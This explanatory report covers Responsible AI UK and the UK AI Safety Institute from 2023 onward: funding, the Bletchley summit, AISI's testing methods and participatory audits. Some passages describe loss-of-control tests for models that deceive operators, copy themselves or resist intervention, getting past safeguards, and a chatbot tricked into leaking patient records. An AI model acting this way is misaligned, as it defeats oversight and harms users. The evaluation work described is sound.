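# Responsible AI UK and the UK's AI Safety Institute: their relationship since 2023

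## Responsible AI UK and the Frontier AI Taskforce: two public programmes of 2023

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) are two publicly funded British bodies that work on the risks of artificial intelligence. RAi UK is a research programme that eight universities run with a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most UK research grants. Its researchers study how AI used in hospitals, police forces, courts and workplaces affects people and institutions. AISI is a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tests the most advanced AI models for serious dangers. AISI started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

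The government announced the Taskforce on 24 April 2023, and RAi UK's grant started a week later, on 1 May. By the time ministers hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November, both had money, leaders and a programme of work. Their work had also taken different directions, though the field's vocabulary makes it easy to misjudge how much they differed.

### Safety, responsibility and other contested words

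A working definition of responsible AI is designing, using and governing AI so that it is fair, accountable and beneficial to the people it affects. UKRI, which funded RAi UK, had no firmer definition. In its call for bids for the programme, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI listed the qualities it wanted (fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and security) and left the winning team to work out what the phrase meant.

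The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science (2023), defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. The models that qualify therefore change over time, and a frontier model of 2023 is nowhere near the frontier in 2026.

A sociotechnical approach treats a technology and the people, rules and institutions around it as one system. If a hospital buys a model that reads scans, for example, a purely technical test measures how often the model is right, while a sociotechnical study would also look at whether tired doctors stop checking its answers and who is accountable to the patient when it is wrong.

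Near-term harms come from AI systems already in use, and include biased decisions, wrongful arrests and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control. The two can overlap, since "near-term" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to size, though commentators often treat them as opposites. For example, a model that helped someone release a pathogen next year would fall into both categories.

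The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. Under this definition, a family losing its benefits because of a faulty algorithm is a matter of AI safety, and an academic who audits the algorithm is doing safety research. The definition therefore doesn't support a division in which responsible AI deals with near-term harms and AI safety with catastrophic risk.

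The two fields differ less in definition than in which harms get staff and money first, and in whether the work starts from the model or from the place where people use it. A government can adopt a broad definition without committing to anything, so how each programme hired, spent and chose its subjects is better evidence of its purpose.

### RAi UK's origins, leaders and money

The plan for RAi UK is older than the Taskforce. The University of Cambridge (2022) had advertised UKRI's call to its own researchers by 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so RAi UK's remit was not drafted in response to that release. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, later called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to AISI's founding paper.

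UKRI wanted a leadership team to join up the AI research it was already funding and to commission more. It fixed the start date at 1 May 2023 and the end date at 31 March 2028. It suggested splitting the initial money about equally between three uses: the team and its own specified research, further research by the consortium, and competitions open to others in the field. That made RAi UK a funder as well as a research group. It was also meant to bring together universities, companies, charities and government departments that were working separately on the same problems. The team stated its belief that "we are here to convene, not to compete" in its first annual report, *Vision to Reality*.

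UKRI warned that bidders without links to its existing AI investments were unlikely to win. This condition favoured people who already ran such investments, as members of the winning team did. Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, RAi UK's chief executive and a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, also directed the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, an earlier UKRI programme that studied machines that act with some independence and when people should trust them. Joel Fischer, who leads RAi UK's research, was the Hub's research director. Kate Devlin, who works on RAi UK's public engagement, ran the Hub's advocacy. RAi UK's head of operations had done a similar job at the Hub.

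Ramchurn's deputy is Gina Neff, who studies the social effects of technology and runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, chairs the council that connects RAi UK to organisations abroad. Sana Khareghani of King's College London, who previously headed the government's Office for AI, leads on policy. Muffy Calder of Glasgow, who leads on skills, works in formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software does what it should. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who studies how societies govern new technologies, leads on public dialogue. The other member universities are Nottingham, Swansea and Queen's University Belfast, according to the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023).

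Hall and Máire O'Neill, RAi UK's lead in Belfast, both sat on the government's advisory AI Council. The minutes of its meeting with two ministers at DSIT on 21 June list them as members (AI Council, 2023). Ministers had therefore heard of both, so a lack of familiarity does not explain why the two programmes stayed apart in 2023.

RAi UK's reports put its grant at £35 million, but ministers first announced £31 million, on 14 June 2023 (UK government, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*). The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) describes a further £4 million from UKRI in May 2024, which very likely accounts for the difference. It is unclear whether the £31 million was all UKRI money. UKRI had offered to pay 80% of the full cost of the work, up to £25 million, which is 80% of £31.25 million.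 The announced figure may therefore include a share that the universities had to find. But UKRI had also mentioned a possible extra £5 million, which would bring its own contribution to £30 million, close to the announced figure.

In the University of Southampton's launch press release, *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), Ramchurn said that "we don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity". He added that AI should be technically safe and accountable, but that people would trust it only if researchers also understood its effects on users' wellbeing and rights. He gave no argument for his prediction that AI won't threaten humanity, and it was his own view rather than a finding of the programme, but it does show where he thought attention should go.

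### Four town halls and 22 roundtables

RAi UK chose its research subjects by consulting people at open meetings, which it called town halls, in London on 26 June 2023, Belfast on 11 September, Glasgow on 25 September and Cardiff on 11 October. About a hundred people came to the London meeting. Hall opened it by complaining that "AI Safety" had suddenly become the buzzword and that "we need some sanity around this", as RAi UK reported the next day. The audience then split into roundtables on standards and regulation, the future of work, health and social care, defence and the courts, and sustainability. There were 22 roundtables by the end of the process. *Connecting UK Research to Responsible AI*, a set of slides by Ramchurn (2024), also lists the creative industries, financial services, manufacturing and large language models among the subjects people raised.

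Out of this came three themes, which the team set out in RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), its guidance to applicants for its largest grants:

- **Responsible AI-powered organisations and economies.** This theme covers how work changes when employers and public services adopt AI, and which principles suit a particular sector, such as healthcare or justice. RAi UK asked for methods that go "beyond testing of individual AI algorithms" and evaluate the whole arrangement of people and machines.
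- **Addressing harms, maximising benefits of AI.** Here the concerns are privacy, bias, accessibility, labour rights, social justice and sustainability. The guidance also raises a technical difficulty, that a system which works in one setting often fails in another, and hence a need for validation and audits.
- **AI law, governance and regulation in an international context.** People have few established ways to challenge an automated decision by a public service, and the EU, China and the US regulate AI very differently. RAi UK wanted research on rules that would protect rights and still give businesses certainty.

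Under the heading of law and governance, RAi UK added that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term safety while "short to medium term risks remain outstanding", the closest the guidance comes to criticising the government. On harms, it also listed AI safety, security and misuse as open questions for applicants, so bids on those subjects would have been in scope.

RAi UK claims in its annual report that the wider community co-created its identity, but this seems to overstate the consultation's influence. UKRI had already told bidders to address governance, the spread of AI through society and the economy, and adoption by businesses, and the three themes stay close to that list. The roundtables probably did more to fill in the detail than to set the direction. The people who attend meetings on responsible AI are also not a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers,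 so a different audience might have suggested different themes.

### The Taskforce and its turn to safety

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Donelan announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, about three times RAi UK's first headline figure. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data so that they can do many different tasks. Safety was part of the Taskforce's brief from the start, but the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gives industry at least as much space. The money was to build "sovereign" British capability and bring foundation models into public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers presented safety largely as the way to win the trust that adoption needed.

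UKRI had given much the same reason for RAi UK, and its call also treats public trust as a condition for the wider use of AI. In the spring of 2023, the two programmes' stated purposes were closer than they would be by the autumn.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as the Taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus would now be safety research before the autumn summit. On 7 September the Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth said the new name reflected the risks that frontier systems might bring. When the Taskforce later became AISI, the work on public services and national capability stayed in DSIT.

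In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government". Formally, it was part of DSIT, whose most senior civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending and whose ministers answered for the taskforce to Parliament. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ramchurn held a research grant, with annual reports to a funder and a review in the second year, and did not report to the Prime Minister.

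Hogarth's hiring was also very different. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, and that researcher had three years of it. He counted 50 years of collective experience by early September and, in the second progress report, 150 by 30 October (Hogarth, 2023). His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend; the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor. By the end of October the Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, which did not include RAi UK. Among them were ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits and the research institute RAND.

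In June several AI companies promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, a kind of access that UKRI had never asked RAi UK's bidders to obtain. Hogarth wanted a neutral outside party to do the testing so that companies would not be assessing their own models, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its maker gives them access. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still working with the companies "to secure this world first model access".

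The Frontier AI Taskforce started with what new models can do. A system that approaches human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and one that gets better at modelling biology could make biological weapons easier to develop. Under this approach, researchers measure the ability first and then work out who might be harmed. RAi UK's roundtables instead started with a hospital, workplace or courtroom and then considered the AI people were using there.

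Each approach has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. A test of a model's abilities can warn of a danger before anyone is harmed, and its result is relevant wherever people use that model. But it will miss harm that depends on the setting, like the doctors who stop checking. Research in a real setting can find such harm, but slowly. RAi UK's largest projects were to start in May 2024 and run for up to 47 months, whereas the Taskforce expected companies to finish training markedly stronger models in the first half of 2024. A model could easily go out of use before a study of that length was finished.

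The Taskforce also worked on social harm, which was RAi UK's specialty. It recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms from AI, and brought in the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help design social evaluations. "Societal harm" was one of four subjects it prepared to demonstrate at the Bletchley summit, along with misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, Chloe Smith, Technology Secretary in June 2023, said the funding package that included RAi UK would complement the Taskforce. But neither of the Taskforce's two progress reports before the summit mentions RAi UK.

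## The Bletchley Park summit and the founding of the AI Safety Institute, November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, the UK Government limited the talks to two kinds of risk from frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems might not act in line with human values and intentions.

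### Why ministers left bias to other forums

The government argued that frontier risks needed urgent international discussion because companies might soon release far more powerful models whose abilities even their developers could not predict. It accepted that bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation mattered, but said other bodies were already dealing with them. It pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process abroad, and it had its own white paper on AI regulation at home. It also wanted a small meeting, which left less room for other subjects.

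In a speech on 26 October, Rishi Sunak said loss of control of AI was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over", according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but he still wanted to act because the consequences would be so serious if it did.

The point about duplication is partly fair. The Council of Europe, for instance, was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. But the summit brought together the heads of AI companies and ministers from the United States and China, and subjects left to other forums lost that audience. The domestic process for dealing with bias was weaker still, because ministers had no immediate plan to back it with new law. Sunak said in the same speech that the UK would not rush to regulate.

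### What the Bletchley Declaration says about fairness and rights

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is broader than the summit's agenda. The signatories say that AI already poses significant risks in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, and call all of them "critically important". They then turn to frontier AI, which they say could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology.

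In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories welcome other forums' work on bias and rights, but set their own agenda only for frontier AI. They aim to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop national policies that include safety testing and more expertise inside government. They also promise to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. None of these commitments was binding. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford noted that governments had agreed principles without a roadmap and were still relying on voluntary regulation, which he thought very likely to be insufficient.

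The discussions also went beyond the agenda. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants raised present harms on both days and wanted governments to tackle them with the "same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. Some argued for safety tests where organisations deploy AI as well as where companies develop it, since some risks depend on context. RAi UK's researchers had been making similar arguments. But the firmest result was companies' agreement to support independent testing of their next frontier models.

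The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists RAi UK among 46 academic and civil society organisations confirmed as attendees, along with the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both study harms from AI already in use. The list does not name individuals, but RAi UK's delegate was probably not its deputy head, Neff, whose *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) describes a first day spent in London.

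### RAi UK at the AI Fringe

Most of RAi UK's visible activity that week was at the AI Fringe, a series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, many of them at the British Library. The company Milltown Partners organised it with about two dozen partners, including Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. RAi UK calls itself a founding partner. The Fringe was separate from the summit, and its organisers wanted to include people and subjects that the government had left out of its guest list and agenda.

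In King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023), Sana Khareghani, RAi UK's policy lead, explained the programme's involvement in the Fringe. She said RAi UK's mission was to promote and bring together responsible AI research from across the UK, and that the Fringe was a chance to show that work to the world and find collaborators abroad. She did not present the Fringe as a protest against the summit.

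On the first afternoon, RAi UK's leaders discussed what they had heard at their town halls. Khareghani and Gopal Ramchurn sat on the panel, and Ottoline Leyser, chief executive of UKRI, gave the keynote. Responsible AI UK promised in its listing for the session, *Responsible AI Research* (2023), to contrast those findings with the summit's outputs, although the summit would not open for another two days. Neff wrote that one worry on the panel was that discussions of responsible AI could ignore regional economies. Members of the team also spoke that week on national security, the future of work, and AI's effects on marginalised communities.

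RAi UK then helped to edit *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, a paper that the AI Fringe partners published in early 2024, and worked with the Alan Turing Institute on the paper's academic section. "Misuse" means something different there than it did at Bletchley. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, argued that authorised users can misuse an AI tool because they don't understand its output. Her example was a police officer who acts on a statistical prediction without knowing how uncertain it is. Testing whether a model helps terrorists would not reveal this problem, and better safeguards against hackers would not prevent it. Oswald proposed training, along with laws specific to policing.

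The same paper's direct criticism of AISI comes from the civil society section, which the Ada Lovelace Institute edited, and not from RAi UK. The section's contributors call AISI's focus on frontier AI too narrow and warn that it might study models only in the laboratory. They want AISI to examine products in hospitals, government and social media. RAi UK's town halls had started from similar settings, but the academic section makes no recommendation about AISI.

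### Neff, Hall and Stilgoe on the summit

RAi UK did not issue a collective verdict on the summit. Several of its leaders gave their own, usually under another title.

Gina Neff was the most prominent critic. On 1 November she told the broadcaster Andrew Marr that the summit was not addressing most people's concerns, such as digital skills and working with powerful AI tools. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes her in that interview as the centre's executive director and does not mention RAi UK. A week earlier, on a panel at the Royal Society, she had raised the prospect that a few companies would control the infrastructure on which the economy depends, which she said the summit would not address either. After hearing Sunak's speech, she wrote that she also wanted stronger regulators and legislation suited to AI's effects on people.

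Neff's claim about skills turned out to be too strong. The chair's summary records a discussion of skills and jobs, but no commitment on either. She also gave no evidence of what most people worry about. The best support for her at the Fringe came from the People's Panel, 11 members of the public who followed the event for four days and then made recommendations. They talked about trust, education, social media, work and regulation, and one of them asked, "Shouldn't we start from talking about what is good for society?" But 11 people cannot represent the country, and sessions at the Fringe may well have influenced what they raised.

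Neff also saw value in the summit. She told Canadian television on 31 October that it would help to identify safety concerns internationally. That evening she met Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson, two social scientists who were going to Bletchley. She wrote that with them in the room, sociotechnical approaches would be "well represented". She objected to the choice of priorities but did not reject international work on frontier risks.

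Wendy Hall gave somewhat different views of the summit in two articles with different co-authors. She wrote the first with Trisha Ray about a week after the summit, when both were fellows of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The University of Southampton, Hall's university, republished it as *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Hall and Ray welcomed China's presence and the range of countries, but complained that non-government participants had learned of their invitations a month or less beforehand, which made travel hard for people who needed visas. They also called the turn towards catastrophic risk "a barrier to deeper engagement" on misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy, and suggested that governments might unite more easily over vague future dangers than over present disputes.

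By December Hall's tone was milder. In *After the Summit*, she and the technology policy consultant Ben Hawes called the event "more of a success than many people thought it could be" (Hawes and Hall, 2023). The paper was published by Southampton's Web Science Institute and gives their own opinions. They thought it reasonable to argue that the summit should have centred on present harms, and to suspect that technology companies had steered it away from them. They were firmer in saying that the guest list included too few organisations that defend human rights. But they considered international work on long-term risk a gain in itself, and one that no other forum seemed about to deliver.

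In a social media post quoted in The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Jack Stilgoe said he was "pleasantly surprised" that the Declaration covered a much broader range of risks than he had expected. The magazine identified him as a professor at University College London who had criticised the focus on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. His brief remark was about the Declaration's text and is little evidence of what he thought of the summit as a whole.

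### Does attention to catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Hall's two articles raise a question that came up repeatedly that autumn, which was whether spending time and money on catastrophic risk comes at the expense of addressing present harms. On the Royal Society panel, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI said that the emphasis on the frontier narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". His company had a commercial interest in how governments defined the frontier, but academics without such an interest made similar complaints. Elena Simperl of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that the emphasis on frontier models overlooked powerful systems that had been doing harm for a decade.

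The claim is true of the summit's own agenda almost by definition, because the talks lasted only two days and time spent on biological weapons could not be spent on biased hiring software. It is harder to say whether the summit took anything away from work elsewhere.

Hawes and Hall thought it was "not obvious" that it had. They wrote that collaboration on near-term risks had begun in other organisations and was complex and tied up with many other political issues. Other events of those weeks support their view. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered safety tests for advanced AI as well as civil rights and workers' protections, which shows that one government could act on both at once. The Oxford Scientist reported a threat to the EU's AI Act that autumn, but attributed it to lobbying by European AI companies.

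The summit may even have helped critics of its agenda by giving them a large audience. In little more than a week, Neff put her case on the BBC, Times Radio, LBC and Canadian television. Hawes and Hall observed that the summit had galvanised many people who were not invited. The Fringe would hardly have existed without it.

RAi UK's budget does not show crowding out either. UKRI had planned the programme before the Taskforce existed, and ministers still confirmed the money after they had funded the Taskforce. Ministers might have spent more on responsible AI had they never become interested in frontier AI, but nobody can observe that alternative. A proper test would compare funding, regulators' staffing or parliamentary time before and after 2023. Neither Hall and Ray's case for the claim nor Hawes and Hall's case against it includes such figures.

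On this evidence, it looks doubtful that concern about catastrophe actively harms work on present problems. The Declaration supports the weaker claim that governments gave frontier AI their most senior attention and firmest commitments. Hawes and Hall's own conclusion was a warning about the future: "Focus on longterm risk should not take resources or political attention away" from other risks.

### AISI's founding paper

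Sunak had announced AISI in his October speech, and the government launched it on the summit's second day. In the founding paper, as updated in January 2024, the UK government said that AISI's mission was "to minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It gave AISI three functions:

- **Evaluation.** AISI would test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and effects on society.
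- **Research.** It would study AI safety more generally, including better methods of evaluation and tools for governance, such as techniques for finding bias in training data.
- **Information exchange.** It would share findings with governments, companies, academics and the public through voluntary channels. It might also help to set up a way for academics and the public to report harms from AI in use.

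AISI was not a regulator. It would not declare any system safe, and companies would remain responsible for their decisions to release a model. Its influence would depend on companies giving it access to their models and on governments and companies acting on what it found.

The first evaluations would cover four areas, for which the government planned to draw on different kinds of expertise:

| Area | What AISI planned to examine | Whose work or expertise it would use |
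|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model could help people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons or spread disinformation | Experts inside and outside government |
| Societal impacts | Psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy | The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, and the research programmes BRAID and RAi UK |
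| System safety and security | How well safeguards hold against determined attackers | Experts in fields such as safety-critical infrastructure and auditing |
| Loss of control | Whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention | Nobody specified |

RAi UK appears only once in the founding paper, under societal impacts. This was a sensible place for the programme because AISI expected to do some of its societal impacts work after a model's release, using data on how people used the model and reports of what went wrong. RAi UK's researchers had contacts in the hospitals, courts and workplaces where such evidence would arise. Societal impacts also included bias, which left AISI's remit in 2025.

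The government promised little, however. It said AISI's evaluations would "build on existing work in the UK ecosystem" and gave RAi UK as one of five examples. The paper included no funding for RAi UK, no agreement between the two bodies and no task for RAi UK. AISI could have kept the promise by reading RAi UK's publications, and there were not yet many of those. By early December RAi UK had held its consultations and funded seven projects worth £1.8 million, on subjects such as generative AI in teaching, along with £300,000 of international partnerships, but it had not chosen its largest projects.

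The UK Government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says that by launch day AISI had agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore, and would "look to work closely" with the Alan Turing Institute. It does not mention RAi UK. A month later, Hawes and Hall wrote that they did not know exactly where AISI would sit in government. Hall chaired RAi UK's international council, so this is mild evidence that the two bodies had not yet held detailed talks.

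The government promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided that AISI could show it still needed that much. The paper gives no figure for the annual amount. AISI would also have priority access to the government's new supercomputers. RAi UK's grant was smaller and had a fixed end date, though it did not depend on a similar promise from ministers.

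### RAi UK's answer to the Declaration

On 6 December RAi UK presented its work as a response to Bletchley. Its statement, published by the University of Southampton, opens with the Declaration's call to work together for "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", and describes RAi UK as driving that cooperation through research on technical, social, legal and ethical problems. It cites the town halls, the first grants and the team's appearances at the Fringe as evidence. King's College London's *King's delivers AI advice with Responsible AI UK* (2023) gives a largely similar account, and adds that the RAi UK team had set up a working group on health and social care.

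This reading of the Declaration was legitimate but selective. The signatories had affirmed the importance of fairness, accountability and human rights, and RAi UK was working on all three. But the research network the signatories resolved to support was for frontier safety, and RAi UK did not claim to be part of it. The statement mentions the summit but not AISI, so it did not pursue the small opportunity in AISI's founding paper.

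In December, Ramchurn, quoted as RAi UK's chief executive, said that the programme now had to quickly address "the harms engendered by current and future AI systems". At the programme's launch he had said that AI would not threaten humanity. He did not withdraw that prediction, but he now included future systems among the programme's concerns.

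## Shared work and separate work, 2024 to January 2025

By 2024 AISI and RAi UK were both examining AI systems for faults. AISI tested models, often with help from the companies that made them, while RAi UK's researchers studied how hospitals, museums and lawyers use AI, with help from patients, teachers and others affected by it. The two bodies shared some subjects and a few people but did little joint work.

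### How AISI tests a model

AISI did not have the staff to test every new model. It chose models by how much computing power had gone into their training and how widely available they would be, which it treated as rough signs of how much harm they might do, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Oliver Ilott, who was AISI's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary.

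In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, UK AISI said that testers need access to two versions of a model, the one the public will get and one that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Attackers can often get round a model's safeguards, so testers who see only the public version may learn little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. AISI also wanted to train models further on specialised material and to talk to each company's own testers.

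Before a model arrives, AISI's researchers write down the test tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers also comment on all of this before the model arrives. A company may be close to release when testing starts, which leaves little time for checking. Drafting the report first also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

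The tests that need the fewest resources are sets of written questions. A language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and AISI checks those marks against human ones. In other tests, the model being tested gets software tools and a task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a target computer and find a hidden item. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search. AISI was trying out a tiered system. Automated tests took a few days, and a worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer work and then, if necessary, several weeks with experts.

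US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed a similar routine when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model shortly before its release that December. Staff first ran early versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks, to catch problems that might make o1 look less capable than it was. They found, for example, that o1 made formatting mistakes when using software tools. Staff adjusted the prompts, ran the full set, found more bugs, went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. UK AISI used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private. The model had ten attempts at each, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt worked. On challenges suited to a technically minded non-expert, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. At the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, both models solved 46%.

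These scores are now only of historical interest, but the number of attempts allowed in scoring still matters. o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges that the American institute used when it had ten attempts, and 35% on average when it had one. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again, so the higher figure is the better guide to the danger. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets one answer and may be unable to check it, so the success rate on a single attempt matters far more in that case.

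The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. They also expected users with more time to get better performance from it, so a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something, though a high score is good evidence that it can.

Some of AISI's early work could have come from RAi UK. For a Bletchley summit demonstration that AISI later wrote up, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, posing as a friend, recommend careers. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model suggested becoming a historian 74% of the time. No real teenagers took part, and AISI said it wanted to base such tests on more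 realistic behaviour. By October 2024, AISI's description of its societal impacts work covered manipulation, unsafe advice, criminal misuse and social destabilisation, but did not mention bias.

### PHAWM's audits by patients, parents and teachers

RAi UK put £3.5 million into Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), one of its three largest projects. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads the project, which has 28 partner organisations and more than 30 researchers at seven universities. Gina Neff, RAi UK's deputy head, leads PHAWM's independent advisory committee, according to the project's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies*. Stumpf argues that the people who audit AI usually understand the technology but may know little about its social effects, and that users and people affected by its decisions rarely get a say.

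The team finished a first version of its auditing software in October 2025 and launched it publicly on 18 February 2026. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages. First, an organisation describes its AI system in plain language. It then invites people who use the system and people who are subject to its decisions. Each participant lists good and bad effects, chooses ways to measure them, sets a standard and passes or fails the system. Finally, the organisation collects the results and can draw up a plan to deal with the problems.

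Neither AISI nor PHAWM can make an organisation act on a bad result. AISI can test a public model without its maker's help, but it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release or to get a version without the usual refusals.

The team held workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents to find out what lay auditors need, and published the results in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026). The participants examined a system that NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients will need hospital treatment in the next year, and a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

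Participants easily spotted possible problems, including some that the developers seemed not to have considered, according to *Empowering non-experts to create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education. They found it much harder to decide how to measure those problems, though worked examples and step-by-step prompts helped. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and disliked having to choose between pass and fail. The software that Glasgow announced in February still asks for a pass or a fail, so the team had apparently not yet acted on that complaint.

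Patrizia Di Campli San Vito, one of the study's first authors, said in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* that vetting by a diverse group makes an application "much safer and more reliable". That may be true, but the workshops showed only that 17 people could find plausible problems in two systems. To show that the systems become safer, someone would have to fix those problems and then measure what happens to patients and children.

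### AdSoLve's tests for medicine and law

Of RAi UK's large projects, AdSoLve works most like AISI. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads it, and her team is building a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for language models in medical diagnosis, mental health support and legal advice. AdSoLve differs from AISI mainly in that clinicians, lawyers and ethicists help choose the tests. The team looks for failures that would harm a patient or a litigant. It also plans to fix some of the failures it finds, for instance by improving how models track the order of events, which matters a great deal in a medical history.

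In the latest results, RAi UK (2025) reported that three NHS trusts had piloted AdSoLve's toolkit, with a 15% reduction in the demographic bias found in diagnostic tools and a 20% increase in clinicians' confidence in AI output. National bodies were considering the toolkit for their guidelines on buying AI. RAi UK did not explain how the team had measured either figure, how many tools or clinicians were involved, or what the starting levels were, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figures are. Greater confidence is also an odd measure of success for a project about the limitations of language models, because more confident doctors would catch fewer mistakes if the tools were wrong as often as before.

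### A hypothetical hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot, built on a commercial language model, to tell patients just home from surgery whether their symptoms need a doctor. Neither AISI nor PHAWM has tested such a system.

AISI would test the underlying model, probably before the hospital had heard of it. Its staff could find out whether the model gives dangerous advice on a set of medical questions, how easily a user can get past its safeguards, and whether it would help someone make a poison. They would not see the instructions the hospital later added, or learn that the ward's nurses had stopped phoning patients at home because they assumed the chatbot was looking after them.

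Under PHAWM's method, the hospital would start by inviting patients, carers and nurses. A carer whose mother speaks little English might write 50 messages in broken English that describe signs of infection, and fail the chatbot unless it refers at least 48 of them to a doctor. A nurse might ask who reads the conversations overnight. Neither would be likely to discover that a hacker could make the chatbot reveal other patients' records.

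The group would probably miss rare failures too. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a panel that reads 200 conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing a case. An automated run of 50,000 conversations would produce about five cases on average, but only if the test questions resemble the messages that cause the failure. The carer is more likely than a government researcher to know what those messages are like, so her 50 messages could be used to build a much larger automated test. AISI and the University of Glasgow mention no exchange of this kind in their accounts of the two methods.

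### Jennifer Williams on the foundation of AI safety

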